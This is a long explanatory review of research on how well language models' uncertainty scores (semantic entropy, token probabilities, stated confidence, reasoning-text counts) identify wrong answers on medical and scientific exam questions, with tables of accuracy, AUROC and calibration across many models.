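In this study, the G-NLL score covered the model's whole written answer, including any explanation after the letter. Suppose a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.9 and then writes 40 more tokens, each with probability 0.95. The letter adds 0.11 to the score and the explanation adds 2.05, for a total of 2.16. On another question, the letter has a probability of only 0.5, but the explanation is just 20 tokens long, again with probability 0.95 each. The total is 1.72. Lower scores mean more certainty, so the second answer counts as more certain although the model was much less sure of its letter.

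Length normalization hides uncertainty about a single token, as in the "anticholinergic toxicity" example. When the answer includes a 40-token explanation, reducing the answer letter's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the normalized probability only from 0.95 to 0.94.

This probably explains the poor results of both token scores, but the researchers did not check it, which they could have done by scoring the letter alone. They did exclude the intermediate steps when scoring the reasoning models, because early tests showed that this made the scores more reliable. G-NLL did better on s1.1-32B, with an AUROC of 0.773, but semantic entropy was still higher at 0.861.

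### How the least accurate models can have good AUROCs

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest AUROC for semantic entropy, significantly higher than the second-place model, s1.1-32B. Llama 3.2 3B was also among the least accurate and worst calibrated models.

These results are compatible because AUROC compares a model's right answers only with its own wrong ones. Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 questions right. Nine of its ten samples agree on each question it gets right, and six of ten agree on each one it gets wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But if we read agreement as confidence, the model is 60% confident in each of its 60 wrong answers, and its ECE is 0.40.

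Now suppose a strong model gets 90 of the 100 right, and all ten samples agree on each of those 90. Of its ten errors, five are also unanimous and five have an agreement of 0.5. Its AUROC is only 0.75, because half of its errors have the same agreement as its correct answers, but its ECE is 0.075. A hospital that accepted only unanimous answers would get 95 answers from this model, five of them wrong. It could get at most 40 correct answers from the weak model. The strong model is therefore more useful despite its worse uncertainty score, unless even a few errors are unacceptable.

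The ranking of the models also depends on the sampling temperature. The main test used 0.6. The table gives the semantic entropy results from a second test at 1.0, in order of AUROC.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 | 0.153 |
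| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.4% | 0.858 | 0.036 | 0.112 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 69.9% | 0.856 | 0.093 | 0.140 |
| s1.1-32B | 83.7% | 0.852 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 0.806 | 0.048 | 0.176 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 | 0.169 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60.2% | 0.708 | 0.040 | 0.225 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.4% | 0.665 | 0.078 | 0.293 |

At the higher temperature, Llama 3.2 3B fell to third place. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the best AUROC, but its accuracy and calibration were worse than at the lower temperature. The two Mistral models did poorly in both tests, so a weak model does not always have a good AUROC.

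### Results by specialty

No model had the best uncertainty scores in every specialty. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the best calibration in about half of them. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model, at 89%, but Llama 3.1 70B was better calibrated, with 85% accuracy. In obstetrics and gynecology, Llama 3.2 3B had the best AUROC although it answered only 51% of the questions correctly.

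The rankings within specialties are based on few errors. A model that is 89% accurate on 145 questions makes about 16 mistakes, so one or two different answers can noticeably change its AUROC.

The same problem affects the results for three closed OpenAI models, which the researchers tested only with semantic entropy. GPT-4.1 was about 90% accurate in the six common specialties, but its AUROC averaged about 0.79, ranging from 0.75 in gastroenterology to 0.90 in cardiology. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini both averaged about 0.72. The researchers were surprised that the OpenAI models separated right from wrong answers less well than some smaller open models. One possible reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are mostly the kind it repeats, as in the example above.

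### What biomedical training improved

Extra biomedical training improved accuracy in the smaller model but generally not in the larger one. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 1 to 6 percentage points in all six common specialties, but did worse in clinical laboratory science and occupational therapy. OpenBioLLM-70B was less accurate than Llama 3.1 70B in five of the six common specialties and only 0.3 points more accurate in the sixth, neurology. It did slightly better in biomedical engineering and clinical laboratory science.

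The uncertainty scores did not consistently improve either. In the test at temperature 1, both biomedical models had a lower AUROC than the general Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Calibration error was lower for the small biomedical model (0.030 against 0.048) but more than twice as high for the large one (0.093 against 0.040).

These pairs do not isolate the effect of the training, because both biomedical models were built on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. But Kim and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they tested older models on MedExQA. One medical version of Llama 2 70B, Med42, was more accurate than the original, and two others, ClinicalCamel and Meditron, were less accurate.

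### Is the speech-language pathology answer key wrong?

All ten open models scored between 27% and 35% on the 130 questions about speech-language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. The three OpenAI models each scored 31%, but between 85% and 94% in the other four MedExQA specialties. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they published MedExQA in 2024. Their best result for this specialty was 33%, and they concluded that models at the time, including GPT-4, lacked a good understanding of the field.

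A faulty answer key would explain the speech-language pathology scores better than ignorance of the field. Larger models know more, and in occupational therapy the open models' scores rise from 71% for the smallest to 87% for Llama 3.1 70B, but in speech-language pathology size makes almost no difference. Semantic entropy was also close to useless in speech-language pathology for the OpenAI models, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. A model that knew part of the subject should answer more consistently on the questions it knows, which would raise the AUROC. If the key is mostly random, consistency can't predict which answers will be marked correct.

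One possible cause is that Kim and colleagues did not update the recorded letters for this specialty when they shuffled the answer options after collecting the questions. If so, the key would be right about a quarter of the time by chance, and even an expert would score about 25%. With 130 questions, 31% is within the normal range of chance. The best models' scores of around 34% are a little high for a completely random key, so some of the recorded answers may be correct.

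In 2026, researchers tested language models on 300 board-style questions in physical therapy, occupational therapy and speech-language pathology. Accuracy was high overall but varied by discipline.

However, Kim and colleagues say that people checked the questions and explanations, and they report no faults in the answer key. The models may also share mistaken ideas about a field that appears rarely in their training text. Asking speech-language pathologists to answer the 130 questions would settle whether the key is wrong. A quicker check would be whether the strongest models choose the same "wrong" option, which would suggest an error in the key.

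Some of the calibration figures are wrong, whatever the cause. For GPT-4.1 in this specialty, *Mind the Gap* reports 0.016 as the average of ECE and Brier score. If a model is right 31% of the time and its uncertainty scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, its Brier score can't be below about 0.21, so the average should be at least about 0.11. The claim that the OpenAI models are well calibrated therefore needs checking.

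### Results by type of question

The researchers also sorted the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure or operation, and other. They used Llama 3.1 70B to assign the labels, then checked 100 of them and found 94 correct.

Most models did best on definition questions, perhaps because these resemble encyclopedia entries. Accuracy on them ranged from 65% to 87%. Procedure questions were among the hardest. Only OpenBioLLM-70B exceeded 70% accuracy on them, but it also had the worst discrimination and calibration on these questions. Semantic entropy generally separated right from wrong answers less well on the question types where the models made more errors, which is where a warning would be most useful.

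The poor results on procedures may come partly from the speech-language pathology questions. The procedure questions seem to come mostly or entirely from MedExQA, because a separate breakdown of the six common specialties has no procedure category. DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 63% on the procedure questions. It scored 31% in speech-language pathology and at least 83% in every other specialty, so a large share of speech-language questions in the procedure group would produce the 63%. If the answer key is at fault, those questions would also make the uncertainty scores look worse.

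### Counting "Wait"

To avoid the cost of repeated sampling, the researchers also tried to estimate uncertainty from the reasoning text of a single answer. They had noticed that the models often asked themselves questions or wrote "Wait" before reconsidering a step. The method counts three things in each response:

1. the number of tokens in the reasoning
2. the number of questions the model asks itself
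3. the number of times it writes "Wait"

A ridge regression, which is a linear formula fitted with a penalty on large weights, turns the counts into a predicted chance that the answer is correct. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the formula was

f = 0.827 − 0.093t − 0.020q − 0.084w

where t, q and w are the rescaled counts of tokens, questions and "Wait". The uncertainty score is 1 − f. If all three counts rise from 0 to 1 on this scale, the predicted chance of a correct answer falls from 83% to 63%.

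The researchers fitted the weights on 40% of the questions, using the correct answers, and tested the formula on the other 60%. The table gives the results for the common specialties.

| Score | DeepSeek-R1-70B AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-70B ECE | s1.1-32B AUROC | s1.1-32B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 0.159 |
| G-NLL | 0.686 | 0.097 | 0.773 | 0.128 |
| Reasoning counts | 0.793 | 0.014 | 0.769 | 0.039 |
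| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.051 | 0.861 | 0.065 |

The counts did much better than the token scores on DeepSeek-R1-70B. On s1.1-32B, their AUROC was no better than G-NLL's and well below semantic entropy's. They had the lowest ECE on both models, but no other score was fitted to marked answers. Semantic entropy might have matched their ECE if the researchers had rescaled it on the same 40% of the questions.

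The weights are specific to each model. More uses of "Wait" predicted a wrong answer for DeepSeek-R1-70B, but for s1.1-32B they predicted a correct one after accounting for length. Longer reasoning predicted errors in both. In the less common specialties, the method still worked well for DeepSeek-R1-70B but gave little improvement for s1.1-32B.

A hospital would therefore need marked questions for each model it used, and probably for each specialty. A simpler version adds the three rescaled counts and needs no marked answers. It usually beat the token scores on AUROC, but was less well calibrated than the fitted version. Both versions need the model's full reasoning text, which was unavailable for the OpenAI models in the study.

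### Decision models on MedQA

Decision models, a newer kind of system, avoid the problem of long answers. They take a question with a fixed list of options and return only a choice and a probability for each option. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models on all 1,273 MedQA test questions in October 2026. They also tested 15 generative configurations, which are ordinary language models with particular reasoning settings.

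In this benchmark, confidence is the probability that a decision model returned for the option it chose. The results show how much the same kind of score can vary between systems, but not which uncertainty method works best on current language models, because Freyer and colleagues did not measure confidence for the generative models. The table lists six of the 13 decision models.

| Decision model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Answers with probability of 0.90 or more | Errors among those |
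|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 0.895 | 0.071 | 77% | 2.7% |
| JEV 1.13 | 88.3% | 0.901 | 0.074 | 69% | 1.7% |
| Decider V1.1 27B | 87.8% | 0.901 | 0.077 | 76% | 3.0% |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 0.811 | 0.134 | 80% | 10.8% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 0.791 | 0.178 | 59% | 12.8% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 | 0.173 | 16% | 3.0% |

Accuracy above a probability cut-off of 0.90 differs between models. JEV and Solar Decide both had an average probability of about 0.98 on these answers, but JEV was right 98% of the time and Solar Decide 89%. Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 models, but it made few high-confidence errors because it gave few high-confidence answers.

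Using a more accurate model is an alternative to filtering answers by confidence. The best generative configuration, GPT-6.1 Sol at its low reasoning setting, got 3.1% of the questions wrong without any filtering. JEV's error rate was lower, at 1.7%, for answers above the 0.90 cut-off, but a person would have to check the remaining 31% of its answers. A confidence score might also reduce GPT-6.1 Sol's errors, but the benchmark did not test one for that model. MedQA is public, so any of these models may have seen the questions in training.

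Repeated sampling would not help with some of the decision models. GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the same option in all three runs for every question it answered, including the 137 it got wrong. Agreement between runs therefore could not identify any of its errors, but its option probabilities had an AUROC of 0.895. This result fits the idea that token probability did poorly in *Mind the Gap* because the explanation affected the score far more than the choice did. The result is not proof, because the decision models are much newer and JEV's developer says it trained the model specifically to give calibrated probabilities.

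## Can a model's stated confidence be trusted on medical questions?

Most people who want to know how sure a chatbot is about a medical answer have to ask it. Researchers have mostly found that the confidence it states on medical exam questions is too high and hardly differs between right and wrong answers. Some recent models do better, partly because they get more of the questions right.

### Twelve models in five specialties

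*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions. Of these, 655 came from official 2023 licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, psychiatry, pediatrics and general surgery. The rest were GPT-4 rephrasings, two per exam question, that kept the clinical details unchanged. The models were prompted to choose an answer and give each of the four options a percentage, with the percentages adding up to 100. The table shows seven of the models.

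| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.5% |

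Stated confidence tended to be higher in less accurate models. Omar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.40 between accuracy and confidence on correct answers, with a P value of 0.001. That P value seems to be based on 60 points, one for each model in each specialty. These points are not independent, because a model with high stated confidence in pediatrics will probably have high stated confidence in surgery too. The overall figures for the 12 models give a similar correlation, about −0.43, but with only 12 points a correlation that strong would appear by chance about one time in six.

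Even a strong correlation between accuracy and confidence across models doesn't show whether a doctor should believe a single answer. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly, and states 70% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. A second model answers only half correctly, and states 90% when right and 60% when wrong. As in the study, the weaker model is more confident on average, but each model is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Accuracy and confidence could also rise together across models while each model stated the same confidence for every answer, which would not help a doctor tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

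Omar and colleagues found little difference between each model's average confidence in its right and wrong answers, so confidence was a poor guide to whether a single answer was right. The largest difference was 5.9 percentage points, for Llama-3-70B, followed by 5.4 for GPT-4o. Four of the 12 models were slightly more confident on average when they were wrong. Omar and colleagues report no AUROC, but GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If its scores were roughly bell-shaped, a difference of 5.4 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60.

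In the same study, four of the five most accurate models stated less confidence on average than their accuracy warranted. GPT-4o's average confidence was 11 points too low. The prompt may explain part of this, since a model that has to divide 100 points among four options will often give some to the options it rejects.

### Stated confidence compared with token probability

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, collected stated confidence and token probability from the same reply. In 2024, they gave nine models 2,522 MedQA questions at temperature 0. Each model had to reply with the letter of its answer and a confidence level from 0 ("not confident") to 100 ("absolutely confident"). The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter. They left out Claude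 and Gemini, whose interfaces did not provide token probabilities at the time.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

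Token probability outperformed stated confidence on every model, and stated confidence was nearly useless for the weakest models. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was above 98% for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones.

The difference matters even for GPT-4o, the best model in the test. Keeping only answers that met a cut-off for stated confidence would have kept about 62% of them, of which 5% were wrong. Using a cut-off for token probability instead would have kept about 72%, of which 2% were wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cut-off to best separate right from wrong among these same answers, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse.

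GPT-4o's Brier scores were much closer, at 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability. Both look good mainly because the model was right 89% of the time. If it had stated 89% for every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.89 × 0.11, or 0.10, so its stated confidence scored no better than a constant. Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, was right 56.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.42 for stated confidence. That is the score it would have had if it had stated 98% for every answer, while stating 56.5% every time would have lowered it to 0.25. Gemma 2 9B had the worst Brier score for token probability, at 0.35.

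Calibration error followed the same pattern. GPT-4o's error was below 10 percentage points on both scores. Phi-3-Medium and Llama 3.1 8B had errors above 20 points, GPT-3.5 above 30 and Phi-3-Mini above 40. Token probability was almost always better calibrated, though stated confidence was better on some of the larger models.

On those larger models, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than token probabilities but a worse AUROC, so it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities tended to cluster near 100%, and GPT-4's median was 100%. Values this high can raise calibration error even when right answers still rank above wrong ones.

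These results may also help explain why token scores did so poorly in *Mind the Gap*, where the scores covered the whole written answer. Bentegeac and colleagues compared the probability of the answer letter with the perplexity of the full reply. On Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.84 for the letter and 0.77 for the full reply, although the reply was only two short sentences. Perplexity did worse on all nine models, so the extra words seem to weaken the score.

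The advantage of token probability has limits. Its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions from mainland China. Bentegeac and colleagues also expect reasoning models to be harder to assess, because they work through many steps before answering.

### Six newer models on 20 specialties

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models but measured only their stated confidence. The study drew 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties and used a two-step prompt from the 2024 comparison on patient cases. The model first answered as "an experienced physician" and explained its choice. A second prompt repeated the question and answer and asked the model to "rate the uncertainty" from 0 to 100. This wording is confusing because 100 meant "definitely certain".

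| Model | Accuracy | Rank | ECE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 3 | 0.060 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 1 | 0.063 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 4 | 0.091 | 3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 6 | 0.092 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 2 | 0.094 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 5 | 0.127 | 6 |

A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated model but came third in accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. The exact calibration ranking is less reliable, because Claude's lead over GPT-5 is 0.003 and Boie and colleagues did no significance tests. They also calculated ECE separately for each specialty, and chance alone adds some error to each result. A model that stated 90% confidence on every question, and was right 90% of the time in the long run, would still have an average ECE of about 0.024 on sets of 100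 questions.

The researchers conclude that calibration improves with size within the GPT-5 family. GPT-5 was better calibrated than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were almost equally well calibrated, even though their accuracy differed by four points.

We can also use the table to estimate the models' average stated confidence. This average can't exceed a model's accuracy plus its ECE, and it reaches that limit if all the calibration error comes from overconfidence. Boie and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 as overconfident, and its limit is 99.8%, so it probably stated close to 100% almost every time. The limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 94.6%. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from stating slightly lower confidence on every question, and Boie and colleagues warn that models may use the scale differently. The main results don't include AUROC, so they don't show whether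 Claude's stated confidence distinguished its correct answers from its errors any better.

Calibration varied as much between specialties as between models. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident and least accurate. The study did not control for difficulty, so the questions in social and preventive medicine may just have been harder, while the models' stated confidence stayed about the same.

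Boie and colleagues also interpret an ECE of 0.10 to mean that at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong. This does not follow, because an underconfident model can have the same ECE, and so can a model that states 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time.

### Why the numbers are so often high

In Bentegeac and colleagues' test, the models mostly gave confidence scores that were multiples of five above 80, whether their answers were right or wrong. Because the models used so few values, many right and wrong answers had the same score.

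In a small study, *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026) typed 120 questions from a Polish specialist exam in gastroenterology into ChatGPT in August 2025 and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 with each answer. GPT-4o's ratings never fell below 8, and GPT-5's never fell below 7. Both models' ratings averaged about 9.4.

| Model | Rated 9 or 10 | Wrong among those | Rated 7 or 8 | Wrong among those |
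|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 112 | 15 (13%) | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| GPT-5 | 107 | 10 (9%) | 13 | 6 (46%) |

Almost half of the answers that GPT-5 gave with a confidence rating of 7 or 8 were wrong, so those ratings were a useful warning. A user who read them as "70% or 80% sure" would have underestimated the risk of error. But GPT-5 rarely gave these ratings, and ten of its 16 errors came with a 9 or 10.

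The AUROC calculated from the published ratings is 0.68 for GPT-5 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. Jaworski and colleagues likewise found a stronger correlation between confidence and correctness for GPT-5 (0.28 against 0.14). The models made only 16 and 18 errors, so they may not differ in this respect. GPT-5 also had extended reasoning switched on, and both models' errors include two questions that the exam board later withdrew.

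The high numbers probably come partly from training on human writing, in which people tend to use round figures, often loosely ("I'm 100% sure"). Later chat training probably adds to the effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared base and chat versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. All six chat versions had higher calibration error on stated percentages than their base versions. Asking a model for its confidence therefore does not avoid the loss of calibration that chat training causes in token probabilities.

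Models also give high confidence ratings to errors in longer medical text. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) tested explanations of radiology reports for patients and found almost no correlation between self-rated certainty and accuracy. The highest correlation was 0.124. The models expressed high confidence in 88% of their most serious errors. The share was 100% for Grok, 94% for GPT-4o mini and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

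### How much depends on the wording?

GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 63% in Omar and colleagues' study and 9.4 out of 10 in the Polish study. Its accuracy differed by only 11 points between the two, so much of the gap in confidence is probably due to how each study asked for it, though the questions and languages also differed. Asking for a percentage for every option seems to change stated confidence more than rewording a request for a single score does.

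Small changes of wording usually matter less. Bentegeac and colleagues told the models that they were medical experts, changed the scale to 0 to 1, and added three solved examples. None of this changed their main findings. On general questions, *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a score between 0 and 1, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence fairly stable when researchers changed the scale or individual words. It was less stable in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, especially when they had to choose from a list of phrases.

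Irrelevant remarks in a prompt can change a model's stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) added short comments to the prompt that expressed criticism or approval, or had nothing to do with the question. Stated confidence rose, while its correlation with the model's token probabilities fell. Telling the model to match its stated confidence to those probabilities had no significant effect. A worried patient and a sceptical doctor may therefore get different confidence levels for the same answer, although the study did not test medical questions.

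A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In the MMLU tests, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* placed the same answer either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale. For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points on Llama 3.1 70B to 35 on Qwen3 30B.

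Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence in some models, but it is not guaranteed to work. Boie and colleagues' second prompt also included the answer in the text to be judged, and GPT-4o still had an ECE of 0.127.

### Can models tell when a question has no good answer?

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which includes noticing when one doesn't know enough to answer. Griot and colleagues (2025) tested it in language models with a question set called MetaMedQA. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, the set has 1,373 multiple-choice items. It extends MedQA with malformed questions and questions about made-up medicine, and every item includes the options "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer".

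Griot and colleagues concluded that language models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. According to the summary in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), they found that models could do well on standard questions and still fail to notice a missing answer, an unanswerable question or a gap in their own knowledge. This failure differs from poor calibration on ordinary exams, where every question has a correct option, so a model never needs to reject every option.

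Nazzal argues that the conclusion is too broad, because confidence can change with the evidence even in a model that fails such tests. He wrote 45 short patient cases in which the diagnosis was either probable Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis, and some had conflicting or missing information. He tested GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on each case with three versions of the prompt. Each answer included a diagnosis, a confidence from 0 to 100, and whether more information was needed.

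Its confidence did follow the evidence, averaging 85% for clear cases with strong evidence and 64% when the evidence was balanced and incomplete. Where a correct diagnosis existed, the model was right in 93.5% of trials, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.876.

That AUROC depends on only seven errors in 108 trials, all of them in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline. Five came from the nine trials in which that evidence conflicted with signs of depression. The model was right in 44% of those nine trials but stated an average confidence of 73%, so its confidence fell far too little in the cases where a doctor would most need a warning. In most other conditions, the model was underconfident.

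### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The same small model did much worse on MetaMedQA. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, a May 2026 preprint, compared the small model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
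| Missing answers recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 had a lower ECE than the small model because its accuracy was 28.5 points higher, while its average confidence was only 11.5 points higher. Higher accuracy may also explain most of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in Boie and colleagues' study. If all of their calibration error was overconfidence, GPT-4o stated about 98% confidence on average and GPT-5 about 97%, and the rest of the improvement came from accuracy. Calibration that depends on high accuracy could disappear on harder questions, where accuracy falls but stated confidence may not.

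The rise in AUROC is better evidence of progress, because a model can't raise its AUROC just by stating a number close to its average accuracy. The Brier scores also show progress. GPT-5.5 scored 0.112, better than the 0.128 it would have received by stating 84.9% every time, whereas the small model scored 0.318, worse than the 0.246 it would have received by stating 56.4% every time. So the claim that stated confidence is poorly calibrated in medicine fits small and older models well, but it is too strong for GPT-5.5 on this test.

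GPT-5.5 still stated high confidence on average when it was wrong, and it failed to recognize almost a third of the missing answers. GPT-4.1-nano was both older and the smallest model in its family, so the comparison also combines differences in age and size. In Nazzal's exploratory comparison of several GPT models, newer or stronger models were not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

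Outside medicine, too, the advantage of larger models is clearer than that of newer ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished questions about spatial reasoning, calculation, exact wording in books and facts a model could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, had the worst score, 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% each time.

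## Which methods hold up on scientific questions?

Agreement between repeated answers has held up best. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, scored 685,000 long answers with four uncertainty methods, and agreement was the only one whose scores matched how often the models were right. The other three were stated confidence, P(True) and a method built on token probabilities. This fits the clinical exam results, where methods that compare repeated answers also did best. But the way the researchers posed the multiple-choice questions guaranteed part of the result, and well-calibrated scores can still leave many individual errors undetected.

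### The same answers for every method

Two runs on the same question can produce different answers. If a researcher tests one method on the first run and another on the second, a difference in results could come from the methods or from the answers. Müller and colleagues avoided this by generating each answer once, storing it, and scoring it with all four methods.

They took 250 questions from each of eight sets (seven if the two parts of ARC count as one). The table gives the average answer length across all the models.

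| Question set | Content | Format | Average answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic problems | Number | 286 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | Number | 414 |
| SciQ | Science facts | Multiple choice | 553 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | Multiple choice | 569 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | Multiple choice | 592 |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | Multiple choice | 838 |
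| SciBench | College-level scientific calculations | Number | 2,302 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | 2,403 |

Seven chat models and five reasoning models, all open models from 2024 and 2025, answered these questions. (A separate experiment on answer letters used up to 20 model versions.) The 685,000 answers come from only 2,000 different questions, so they contain much less information than 685,000 answers to different questions would.

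Models that see four options together may favour a letter or position regardless of the content. To prevent this, Müller and colleagues put each option in a separate prompt. For a question about which planet has the shortest year, one prompt would ask whether the answer is Mercury, and another whether it is Venus. The model reasons at length about the option and decides whether it is correct. The researchers then use a follow-up prompt to extract the verdict from the long answer. They collect ten answers to each of the four prompts, or 40 per multiple-choice question. Each question in the calculation sets has one prompt, and the follow-up prompt is used to extract the final number.

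Mistakes in recording the verdicts could distort every score. As a check, three models read 10,000 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave on MMLU, and all three agreed on 97.7% of them. The check did not include GPQA, where the answers are longer and probably harder to interpret.

### Answer-letter probabilities after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which only continues text, to follow requests. To measure its effect on token probabilities, Müller and colleagues asked base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models for single-letter answers to 25,316 questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GPQA and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen letter, after rescaling the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1.

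Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whatever the question. Suppose a base model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.85 on a question it knows and 0.40 on one where it is mostly guessing. After instruction tuning, those probabilities might be 0.999 and 0.998. A user who checked every answer below 0.90 would catch the guess from the base model but not from the tuned one. The effect appeared in most of the model families, though some Mistral models were the main exception.

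Calibration error was also much higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. Müller and colleagues conclude that token probabilities can represent uncertainty about a fact but become unreliable when an answer depends on several steps of reasoning. A simpler explanation for the tuned models is that if confidence stays near 0.99, harder questions raise the calibration error just by lowering accuracy.

Müller and colleagues argue that the differences between extreme probabilities are mostly noise, so flattening the distribution would not help. They did not test this, and two earlier results suggest otherwise. Flattening largely repaired the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' chat model, and in Bentegeac and colleagues' test, GPT-4's token probabilities ranked medical answers well even though they clustered near 100%. Such clustering makes the probabilities useless as percentages and makes it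 hard to choose a sensible threshold, but they can still rank answers well.

The comparison with base models also has a weakness, because some of the spread in their probabilities may come from difficulty with the prompt format. In tests of the prompt, before any rescaling, the base models put an average of only 24% of their probability on the four answer letters, compared with 99% for the instruction-tuned models and 70% for the reasoning models. A plainer prompt raised the base models' share to 59%, but Müller and colleagues used the original prompt for all the models because it had the best overall average.

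### Why some reasoning models keep their uncertainty

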